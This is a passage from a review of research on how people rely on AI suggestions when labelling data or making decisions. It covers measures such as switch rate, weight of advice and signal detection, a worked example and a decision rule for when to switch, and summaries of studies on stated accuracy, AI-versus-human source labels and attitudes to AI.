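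The order of the questions may have mattered too. Workers reported their belief only after committing to a final answer, and were told on the page that they were in effect rating that answer. Anyone who had just overruled the model had a reason to report that it was probably wrong. Workers gave their trust ratings after all 40 predictions, so they already knew how the model had done when they rated how much they had trusted it in the first half.

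Observed accuracy changed both beliefs and acceptance, so the study does not show that beliefs are irrelevant to acceptance. But the probability workers give for each item can be influenced by whatever number is on the screen. The workers had little at stake and were weak at the task. Their first answers were right 54% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second. A confidence score might have more influence if it were the only information people had about the model, as earlier studies found.

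### When trust falls and reliance stays put

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch with experienced professionals. NASA researchers edited drafts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could question the LLM about the papers as they worked. On one task they used an ordinary interface that linked the LLM's answers to passages in the papers. On the other they used PaperTrail, which breaks each answer into separate claims, matches these to evidence and points out relevant claims that the answer omitted.

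With PaperTrail, participants' average trust in the LLM fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point questionnaire (d = 0.44, p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not detectably change. Reliance, measured as the share of the draft's wording that survived editing, was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.313).

This is weak evidence that trust and reliance diverge, because the analysis covered only 26people, few enough to easily miss a moderate change in reliance. The correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57 with the ordinary interface and 0.06 with PaperTrail, but with so few people the plausible ranges are roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and −0.3 to 0.4, so the true correlations could be the same. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because they rushed through without using the system. Those may well have been the people who relied on the draft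 most.

The reliance measure gives the same score to someone who checks every claim and finds nothing to correct and someone who never reads the draft. Many participants also complained of too little time and slow responses, so some may have distrusted the text and submitted it anyway. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly found in interviews that students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more, partly because asking a person risked embarrassment.

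### Asking before or after the work

Asking freelancers how accurate the AI is before they start may make them watch for mistakes or guess what the study is about. If the researcher asks afterwards, freelancers who accepted nearly everything may decide that the AI must have been good. Their acceptance may then have produced their stated belief, which is a serious problem if the researcher wants to know whether belief causes acceptance.

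Fu and Hanaki moved their questionnaire from one place to the other. In their experiment, students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some of them partly or wholly written by GPT-2, an early LLM. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final one. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

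weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and ends at 60 has given it a weight of 0.5.

In November 2023 and October 2024, 87 students received advice from ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or from other students. After the task, but before seeing their results, they answered a question about whether AI or humans could give more accurate responses. In 2025, another 133 students answered the same question before starting the task. Their advice came from ChatGPT, from students in the earlier sessions or from experts in linguistics.

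Among students advised by ChatGPT, moving the question made no detectable difference to how many thought AI was more accurate, but the average weight they gave ChatGPT's advice was 0.592 in the earlier sessions and 0.505 in 2025. Among students advised by other students, stated beliefs differed between the earlier and 2025 sessions (p = 0.0091), but the average weight was nearly the same (0.326 and 0.322).

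These results don't isolate the effect of asking the question before or after the task, because the year changed too. Students in the ChatGPT groups used it on 1.2 days a week in November 2023 and on 3.0 days in October 2025. The weight they gave its advice also rose between the 2023 and 2024 sessions, although both groups answered the question after the task. Fu and Hanaki think differences between the groups of students are the more likely explanation for the later fall, which seems reasonable. A proper test would randomly assign people in the same session to answer before or after the task.

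In the earlier sessions, students gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice as much weight as their peers' advice, although the two were almost equally accurate (72.1% and 71.9%, counting each point of error as a point lost). They gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, slightly more than ChatGPT's in the same year. That ranking is weakly supported because the test behind it treated each student's 30 answers as if they came from different people.

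Students who thought the kind of adviser they had (AI or human) was more accurate gave its advice 0.086 more weight. But controlling for that belief, and for how often students used ChatGPT, did not shrink the gap between the weight given to ChatGPT's advice and to peers' advice. Either something other than belief in accuracy caused most of the gap, or a single question about whether AI or humans are more accurate was too crude to capture the belief. Asking students to estimate each adviser's accuracy as a percentage would have helped to determine which explanation was right.

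### A plan for an annotation project

A project can avoid most of these problems with a few short questions and careful records. *CRiDiT* (2026), which tracked people's trust in a chatbot, shows the general design. Its researchers asked questions before, during and after the interaction. They also kept a step-by-step log of people's ratings and the system's actions, in which the response to each action appears in the following record. For freelancers who label photographs in batches of 50, the questions could be:

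| When | Question |
|---|---|
| At sign-up, well before the work | A short scale of attitudes to AI |
| Before the first suggestion, for a random half of annotators | "Of the next 50 photographs, how many will the AI label correctly? How many would you label correctly alone?" |
| On a random tenth of photographs, after the suggestion appears but before the final answer | "How likely is this suggestion to be right?" |
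| After each batch | "On how many of the last 50 photographs was the AI right?", with a bonus for accuracy |
| At the end | One rating of competence, for comparison with other studies, and a choice of AI for the next batch |

Asking only half the annotators at the start shows whether the question affects them. If that half accepts suggestions about as often as the other half, the question probably did not prime them much. The same comparison works for the random tenth of photographs. The project should pick these photographs in advance, because asking only when the annotator and the AI disagree would turn the question into a warning. If the screen shows a confidence score or stated accuracy as a percentage, asking for counts makes it harder for annotators to copy the number.

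For every photograph, the project should record the AI's suggestion, the AI's version, the annotator's final answer and the time taken. On at least some photographs, annotators should answer before they see the suggestion, so that the project can calculate the switch rate (how often they change to the AI's label after first choosing another). The project also needs gold labels for some photographs, both to calculate the accuracy bonus and to check whether annotators who think highly of the AI are right.

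For subjective labels, such as how hostile a post is, the questions must specify whose judgment the AI's labels are compared with. The project could ask how many of the AI's next 50 labels most annotators would agree with, and base the bonus on the labels other annotators then choose. It could also ask how many the annotator would personally agree with, but it should not pay a bonus for that answer, because annotators could earn it by agreeing with the AI as often as they had predicted.

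## What counts as compliance, and when it is right to comply

Compliance means giving the AI's label because the AI suggested it, so a matching final label isn't enough to show that a worker complied. A worker who had already answered "bear" when the AI suggested "bear" has only agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

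Agreement can be high even when an AI's advice changes little. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical studies in which 330 clinicians made over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%. The researchers measured the effect of the advice by subtracting an index of agreement between the clinicians' first answers and the AI's from the same index for their final answers. The largest difference in any study was 0.27.

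A switch from "dog" to "bear" is better evidence of compliance, but it doesn't prove that the worker believes in the AI's skill. Almog notes that people who misread a photograph may find the right answer when they look again with the suggested label in mind. This is compliance, because they would not have switched without the suggestion. But a suggestion from a system they thought poor might have worked just as well. An unsure worker might also have changed the answer on a second look without a suggestion. This matters most in tasks with two labels, where any change of mind produces the AI's answer. A project can estimate how often workers change their answers unprompted by sometimes offering a second chance without a suggestion.

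### A worked example

Suppose an annotator labels 100 items, answers each one before seeing the AI's suggestion, and can then keep the first answer or switch.

| First answer and suggestion | Items | Switches | Correct final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 61 | – | 61 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the annotator right | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Both wrong, same label | 4 | – | 0 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 2 | 1 | 0 |
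| Total | 100 | 24 | 83 |

Of 100 items, the annotator's first answers are right on 70 and the AI's suggestions on 85. The annotator and the AI agree on 65 items before the annotator switches any answers and on 89 afterwards. The final labels alone would show 89% agreement, but the annotator complied, by switching to the AI's suggestion, on only 24 items.

The final labels are 83% accurate, much better than the annotator's 70% alone but slightly worse than the 85% from always following the AI. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 94%. Switching on a random 24 of the 35 disagreements would give about 80 correct labels on average, so this annotator had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not enough to make up for the good ones rejected.

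Researchers can summarise the same table in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | 89 of 100 items | 89% |
| Switch rate | 24 of 35 disagreements | 69% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 22 of 35 disagreements | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 of 24 items | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 9 items | 44% |
| Overcorrection | 6 of 85 right suggestions | 7% |
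| Undercorrection | 10 of 15 wrong suggestions | 67% |

The switch rate is the most direct measure of compliance. It needs no gold labels, so it also works for subjective tasks. But some researchers divide by the number of disagreements and others by the number of suggestions, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. In Almog's control group, workers switched on 64.0% of disagreements, which was 30.5% of all rounds. Campagner and colleagues define the switch rate as changes of answer as a share of all suggestions. Under that definition, the annotator in the example has a switch rate of at least 24% rather than 69%.

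A switch rate also doesn't show whether people were right to switch, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports accuracy on the items where the first answer and the advice differed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches when their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the suggestion was wrong. Not switching in the first case is under-reliance (6 items in the example), and switching in the second is over-reliance (5 items).

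Describing a person's judgement takes both ratios, as the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates. They asked 200 people on Prolific to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The suggestions came from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that was 86% accurate. But the researchers selected the 16 reviews so that the classifier was right on only half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. Among people who saw suggestions without explanations, relative AI reliance averaged 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%.

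When a suggestion contradicted their answer, people switched to it 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues read the low rate of switching to wrong suggestions as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people rejected right suggestions almost as often. When certain words in the reviews were highlighted to explain the suggestions, people switched to 39% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones, which suggests slightly better judgement.

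In pre-annotation there is no first answer, so researchers can't calculate the switch rate or either ratio. If they have gold labels, they can still count overcorrection, in which the annotator replaces a right suggestion with a wrong label, and undercorrection, in which the annotator leaves a wrong suggestion in place. Suppose a pre-annotation project ended with the same 100 final labels as the example. The annotator would have left 10 of the 15 wrong suggestions in place, but only five of those suggestions would have replaced a correct answer. Without help, the annotator would have chosen the same wrong label on four of the other items and a different wrong label on the fifth, so treating all 10 as over-reliance would overstate it.

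### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

Signal detection theory can also describe this behaviour. It measures separately how well people can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats a correct suggestion as the signal. The hit rate is how often people accept a right suggestion after a wrong first answer, and the false-alarm rate is how often they accept a wrong suggestion after a right first answer. The hit rate therefore equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus relative self-reliance.

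Researchers use these two rates to calculate sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is the distance between the average signal and the average noise, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Here it measures how different right and wrong suggestions seem to the annotator. When sensitivity is zero, the annotator accepts both equally often. Response bias is a readiness to accept or reject suggestions, whatever their quality. A negative value means the annotator leans towards accepting.

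The annotator in the example has a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a bias of about −0.4. The averages for the hotel reviews without explanations give a sensitivity of about 0.04 and a bias of about 0.6, so those participants tended to reject suggestions and could barely tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

According to *Beyond AI advice*, a lean towards accepting the AI's suggestions helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and a neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate. Perceived competence should therefore matter, because annotators can use their belief about how often the AI is right to decide which way to lean.

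### When to switch

By a common definition, people rely on an AI appropriately when they agree with its correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) quotes this definition but warns that appropriate reliance is not a well-defined term. Annotators cannot follow the definition as an instruction, because they would need to know the right answer already. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the definition confuses bad decisions with bad luck. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks the answer with the best expected payoff.

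For a worker who wants only to be right, that leads to a simple rule. Suppose the worker has chosen "dog" from m labels and believes this is right with probability p. The AI, which is right with probability k, suggests "bear". Assume that the worker and the AI make errors independently, and that each, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels.

Before seeing the suggestion, the worker gives "bear" a probability of (1 − p)/(m − 1), an even share of the remaining doubt. If the photograph does show a bear, the AI suggests "bear" with probability k. If it shows a dog, the AI suggests "bear" with probability (1 − k)/(m − 1). The two possibilities therefore have these relative weights:

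bear: k × (1 − p)/(m − 1)

dog: p × (1 − k)/(m − 1)

The number of labels cancels out. "Bear" is more likely than "dog" when k(1 − p) is greater than p(1 − k), which simplifies to k > p. The worker should switch whenever the AI's accuracy (k) is higher than their confidence in their own answer (p).

When p is 0.70 and k is 0.85, as in the earlier example with 16 labels, the AI's label has a 63% chance of being right and the worker's own has a 26% chance. Switching is clearly the better choice, but it will replace a correct answer about a quarter of the time. Each of those cases counts as over-reliance under the common definition, although the worker did nothing wrong.

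Almog derives the same threshold more simply, by comparing p, the chance of being right after keeping one's answer, with k, the chance of being right after following the AI. Almog also shows that a penalty for visible AI use lowers the threshold.

With numerical labels, a person can compromise between their own answer and the AI's. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the suggestion that the person moves. Like the switch rate, it doesn't show whether the answer became more accurate. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 when the gold label is 50 is 10 points out both before and after. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and average zero, the best weight is the person's mean squared error divided by the sum of both mean squared errors. For example, if the person is typically 20 points out and the AI 10, the best weight is 400/(400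 + 100), or 0.8.

### What a wrong belief costs

Now suppose the worker wrongly believes that the AI is right only 60% of the time. If the worker is 70% sure of every answer, they never switch to the AI's answer, and their accuracy stays at 70% when it could have been 85% if they had accepted its suggestions.

But confidence usually varies, and then the same mistake lowers accuracy less. Suppose the worker is 95% sure on half the photographs, 70% sure on a quarter and 20% sure on the rest, and that these figures are accurate. Their average is still 70%. If the AI is right on 85% of each group, a worker who knows this keeps the answers they are 95% sure of, follows the AI on the others, and gets 90% right. A worker who thinks the AI is 60% accurate also keeps the answers they are 70% sure of, and gets about 86% right. Misjudging the AI's accuracy matters only on items where the worker's confidence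 lies between the AI's real accuracy and the accuracy the worker believes it has.

A project can therefore learn more from annotators' confidence in each answer than from their average accuracy, because the spread in confidence determines how many of their decisions could change depending on how competent they think the AI is.

Workers can also go wrong by overestimating themselves. A worker who is right 70% of the time but feels 90% sure will also refuse every suggestion, even with an accurate opinion of the AI, and will lose the same 15 points. Someone who sees only the refusals can't tell whether the worker underestimates the AI or overestimates themselves. Another worker may judge both averages correctly but rely on them for a photograph where they don't apply, for example by accepting "bear" for a clear picture of a dog because the AI is usually right. Others may want something besides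 accuracy, such as finishing sooner or looking independent to an employer, and for them the threshold that maximises accuracy is the wrong one.

### When errors are not independent

In practice, the annotator's errors and the AI's are rarely quite independent, since a badly blurred photograph is hard for both. In the worked example, both are right on 61 items and both are wrong on 6, which is close to the 59.5 and 4.5 expected if their errors were independent. But they give the same wrong label on four of those six items, whereas if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would match only 1 time in 15.

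When the annotator and the AI share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. Under the rule's assumptions, a label they agree on would be right 99.5% of the time. In the example, it is right on 61 of 65 items, or 94%. When they disagree, the AI's label is right 69% of the time, rather than the 63% the rule implies, because shared mistakes never appear as disagreements.

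A worker who is only 40% sure of an answer should compare that with the AI's accuracy on equally difficult pictures, not with its overall accuracy of 85%. The worker should switch to the AI's answer if the AI is right on 50% of those pictures, but not if it is right on only 30%.

The right choice also depends on which mistakes the AI makes. Suppose it recognises 85% of dogs and 85% of bears, but calls 12% of dogs bears. It suggests "bear" to a worker who is 70% sure of "dog" and has no other particular label in mind, so that "bear" gets only 2%. The weight for "bear" is then 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017, and the weight for "dog" is 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084. The worker should keep "dog", although their confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If the worker had instead given "bear" the whole remaining 30%, its weight would be 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and switching would be right. An experienced annotator who has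 learned which labels an AI often confuses therefore has good reason to depart from the simple threshold.

How much this matters depends on the task. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best way to combine people's information with an AI's gave similar results to the way that would be best if the two were independent given the truth. People were slightly more accurate on statements the AI was confident about, but by less than two percentage points. The connection seems stronger with blurred photographs. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, found that the AI also did badly on the images people had low confidence about.

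### How closely people follow the rule

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They recruited 132 Mechanical Turk workers to label 256 noisy images with the same 16 categories that Almog later used. The suggestions came from three versions of VGG-19, an image-recognition network from the 2010s, which the researchers trained to perform below, at and above the human level. Each worker saw suggestions from only one version, on 192 of the images, and labeled the other 64 without help. The suggestions appeared next to the image from the start, as a grid of the 16 labels in which darker green meant more confidence.

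Workers did better with help from any of the three versions, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to an upper limit that counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have labelled it correctly, like the 94% in the worked example. When their confidence was low, they did far better than they would have by copying the AI, so they were not just accepting its suggestions whenever they felt unsure.

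Annotators in an ordinary project would probably do worse. The researchers offer three explanations for how well these workers did. They learned the correct answer after every image, so they could discover which pictures the AI handled badly. They also rated their confidence each time, which may have made them think harder, and they were judging everyday objects, which most people recognise well. The display may also have helped, because it showed when the AI's prediction was split between several labels. Workers gave no initial answer on the images where they had help, so the study can't show how often they switched.

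Almog's control group labelled similar pictures under conditions closer to real annotation. The workers knew that the AI was 85% accurate. They saw one suggested label with no confidence score, and after each answer they learned only whether the AI agreed. Their accuracy rose from 55.3% to 79.1%, but they would have reached 85% by accepting every suggestion, and only about a quarter of them did better than that.

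Workers can fall short by switching at the wrong rate or by switching on the wrong items. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses by calculating the best result possible for someone who switches as often as the worker did. In the worked example, the annotator switched 24 times, and only the AI was right on 24 items. Switching on exactly those items would have scored 94%, so by this standard the whole 11-point shortfall came from switching on the wrong items.

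Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation overstates how well people could have done, because it treats every outcome as predictable, but a coarser version supported the same conclusions.

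If that pattern is common, correcting annotators' beliefs about an AI's overall accuracy will often bring only modest gains, because an overall figure helps them decide how often to switch but not when. Participants in the more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also struggled with individual suggestions. They correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% when it came with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

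The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to testing why people depart from the rule. In its first stage, 1,501 people on Prolific each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Alongside each statement, they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true, based on output from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had no internet access in the experiment. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements marked 70% were true. They explained this to participants and checked that participants understood it. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and learned the right answer each time.

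Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they were less accurate than if they had followed it.

A second stage with new participants tested a division of labour based on this pattern. People were right on 68.9% of statements without the AI's help, and on 72.3% when they made every decision with the AI's figure in view. Accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest.

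Participants' answers suggest that they overruled a confident AI because they were overconfident in their own judgment, rather than because they thought too little of the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how participants combined their own information with the AI's. Using both perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points.

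These estimates assume that everyone combined information in the same way, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. The study's design may also partly explain why doubts about the AI played a small role. Participants had a trustworthy probability for every statement and had passed a test on what it meant, so they had little reason to misjudge the AI. Annotators who know only a single overall figure, or none, can misjudge it much more easily.

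An earlier study of professional radiologists, by Agarwal and other colleagues (2023), found the opposite. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave the AI's information a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87. The same calculation for the fact-checkers gives 0.8 and 1.6. Both groups used the AI too little, but the radiologists mainly underrated its information, while the fact-checkers overrated their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. Two studies of such different tasks can't establish that, but they give a project reason to find out whether its annotators underrate the AI or overrate themselves before trying to raise their opinion of the AI, since that would have changed very little for people like the fact-checkers.

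## Beliefs held before the first suggestion

Annotators can form a belief about an AI's skill before they see any of its labels. This belief can come from their general attitude toward AI, from the word "AI" next to a suggestion, or from an accuracy figure in the instructions. Researchers can randomly vary the wording and the figure to measure their effects, but they can't randomly assign attitudes, so the evidence about attitudes is harder to interpret.

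### General attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues first asked 3,187 Americans on Prolific six questions about AI and automation, each on a seven-point scale, and averaged each person's answers into an attitude score. A week later they invited the same people to check the emissions figures, presenting this as an unrelated job so that the survey would be less likely to influence the work. Only 1,230 took part, so the researchers filled the remaining places with people who had not taken the survey. As a result, they had attitude scores for fewer than half of their 2,784 annotators.

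Each annotator checked ten tables. The results count only the last seven, for which the researchers had made four suggestions wrong and three right. Annotators with less favourable attitudes to AI rejected more suggestions, including more of the right ones, but they were more accurate overall and missed fewer errors. The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable attitudes, so a project that recruits in the usual way may well get annotators who let errors through.

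Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but this is a correlation. People who are wary of AI may also be more careful with tables, or more suspicious of any figure they are given. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so the researchers couldn't check whether the wary annotators were simply better at the task.

The survey also measured attitudes to AI in general, not beliefs about this AI. Nobody asked the annotators how many of the ten suggestions they expected to be right, so it is unclear whether wariness made people check more closely by lowering that expectation.

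The wary annotators' advantage probably depended on how bad the suggestions were, too. Only three of the seven were right, so anyone inclined to reject suggestions had the odds on their side. Suppose one annotator rejects 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than another, and also 10 points more of the right ones. On these seven tables, the difference in accuracy would be

(4/7) × 10 − (3/7) × 10 = +1.4 points

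With an AI that is right 85% of the time, it would be

0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 10 = −7 points

A favourable attitude should therefore help when the AI is better than the annotator, and there is some evidence that it does. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject loan applications. The AI was right on seven of the ten cases, while people working alone in a small pilot study were right 43% of the time. Participants who were generally more inclined to trust automated systems switched to the AI's answer more often (a correlation of 0.27) and were somewhat more accurate (0.20). They answered the trust questions after the task, so their experience with this AI may have affected their answers. Still, both studies fit the idea that people who like AI accept more of its suggestions, whether or not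 the suggestions are good.

### Three bad suggestions, a typed correction and a bonus

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. For half of the annotators, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. The researchers expected this to create a lasting impression, partly because earlier work had found that people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. But it made no detectable difference to how annotators treated the other seven suggestions.

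The researchers offer two explanations. Annotators may have arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change, or they may have checked each table afresh without thinking much about the AI's record. A third possibility is that many annotators accepted the three wrong figures without noticing the errors, and so thought the AI had been right each time. The researchers never asked annotators to estimate the AI's accuracy, so the result can't show whether the bad start left their beliefs unchanged or changed them without affecting acceptance.

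The second feature was extra work for half of the annotators, who had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it. In a simple comparison of the two groups, those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). In the regression, which controlled for the other conditions and the annotators' characteristics, the requirement again reduced both total rejections and rejections of correct suggestions, but accuracy was unchanged. Neither analysis shows that accuracy fell, although the paper's abstract mentions only the requirement's drawbacks.

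Beck and colleagues think annotators rejected fewer suggestions to avoid the effort of correcting them. Some annotators may have had a better reason, because a person who has to find a replacement may discover that the suggested value was right. In either case, having to type a number changed how many suggestions people accepted, but presumably not what they thought of the AI, since it gives no information about how good the AI is.

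The third feature was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of annotators, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. It had no meaningful effect. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that annotators were already doing their best at a hard task. For example, only 21% of annotators got a table from the company BlackBerry right. The suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

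### The word "AI"

To isolate the effect of advice's stated source, researchers give people the same kind of advice and change only that source. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, using an experiment they advertised on Prolific as a data-labelling job. Forty-six people looked at X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet. Above each X-ray was a suggestion such as "AI: Fractured" or "Other participants: Fractured", and they pressed a key to agree or disagree. Everyone saw 196 images with suggestions from each source, and a message urged them to respond faster if they were slow.

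The researchers made up the suggestions and attributed them to either "AI" or "other participants". They meant both sets to be equally accurate, but because of a coding error the "AI" suggestions were right 64% of the time and the others 67%. People agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and 26% of the wrong ones. The attribution made no detectable difference to how often they agreed, but they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the "AI" suggestions.

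A second experiment, with another 46 people, replaced the other participants with "trained radiologists". Responses to the AI were again slower, by 47 milliseconds. Agreement differed only when the suggestion was correct and there was no fracture. In those cases, people agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88% of the time.

To find out what the delay meant, Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one of the two totals reaches a threshold. If people thought less of the AI's advice, evidence for agreeing with it should build up more slowly, but the researchers found no sign of that. According to the model, people instead set a higher threshold for the AI, so they needed more evidence before deciding either way. The researchers attribute the delay to greater caution with the AI rather than a belief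 that it was less reliable.

That conclusion is tentative, since the researchers didn't ask participants how reliable they thought the AI was, and the evidence for a higher threshold was much weaker in the second experiment. Participants also tended to agree with advice whoever it came from, and in the model this effect was at least five times as large as the effect of the label. The label may have mattered little because the researchers picked the fractures that were easiest to see, so participants could check the suggestions themselves.

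In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment with faint striped patterns, by contrast, the odds of switching were about four times as high when the adviser was an algorithm. The results may differ partly because people expect AI to be good at some tasks and bad at others. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested this with 436 Americans on four tasks. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic.

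Each item had two possible answers, and participants showed how sure they were by moving a slider between them. They then saw advice and could move the slider again. The researchers told everyone the advice was 80% accurate. Half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from a person. In fact, the advice was always the average answer of about 50 earlier human participants, which the researchers sometimes shifted at random. At the end, participants said whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

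| Task | Expected to do better | Moved slider after "AI" advice | Moved slider after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Income | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm | Average person | 34.0% | 39.8% |

On all four tasks, people responded about six percentage points more often to the kind of adviser they expected to be better. The odds that an individual moved the slider were also about 28% higher when their belief in their adviser was one standard deviation stronger. Among those who moved it, the distance did not depend on the adviser's label or on their belief in the adviser. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore suggest that people first decide whether to use advice, based partly on what they think of its source, and then decide how much to change their answer.

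This is some of the most direct evidence that a belief about an AI's skill affects whether people use its suggestions. It also suggests that an accuracy figure doesn't replace what people already believe, since everyone had read that their adviser was 80% accurate. But the effect was modest. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more, with an increase of one standard deviation lowering the odds of moving the slider by about 44%. Some people who moved the slider also kept their answer and only became more or less sure of it.

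The researchers also didn't assign the beliefs at random, and most participants reported them only after the task. A small group was asked both before and after, and their answers showed no systematic change, so the work itself is less likely to have produced the beliefs. The link was about as strong in the United Kingdom as in the United States, but in Asia it was weaker and could have been due to chance. It was also inconsistent across the accuracy levels stated for the painting task. At 80%, people who believed more strongly in their adviser were more likely to move the slider. At 65% there was no link, and at 95% the estimate was negative.

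Experts may care less whether advice is said to come from an AI or a person. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether photographs of skin lesions called for a biopsy. The advice came from a real image-recognition network, which was right on 83.3% of the images. The doctors changed their answers 29.7% of the time when they thought the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from a person. Those with more years in practice were less likely to change their answers in either case. The study had too few doctors to tell whether their beliefs about AI made a difference.

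A much larger experiment with professionals found that attributing a suggestion to an AI rather than a person mattered only when the suggestion was wrong in a particular direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had teachers review student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate grade. Some teachers believed that another person had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the one the work deserved.

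The training module *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes the experiment, in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' grades were still too low on average, and the error was 22% larger if they thought the suggestion came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. When the suggestion was too generous, its supposed source made no measurable difference.

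These teachers deferred to the algorithm even though they rated its ability lower than a colleague's, whether it was harsh or generous. They were also, on average, mildly unwilling to let AI grade students. Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers held harshness against the algorithm less than against a colleague, so a harsh algorithm seemed less incompetent than it otherwise would have. Perceived competence still matters in this explanation, but less than the ratings alone would suggest, because the lower-rated adviser had more influence. The pattern may also be specific to grading, since a low mark can look like the result of careful reading, while it is hard to say what would make an image label harsh.

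### A stated accuracy figure

Telling annotators how accurate an AI is should be the simplest way to give them a correct belief about it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on whether people use such a figure. The experiments used the speed-dating task that Rechkemmer and Yin later adopted. In both studies, people answered before seeing the model's prediction, and halfway through they learned their own score and the model's.

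In the first experiment, some of the 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and saw that figure again with every prediction. The researchers had built models that reached these accuracies on a test set, but chose 40 cases on which all the models gave the same answers, so any difference between the groups had to come from the stated accuracy.

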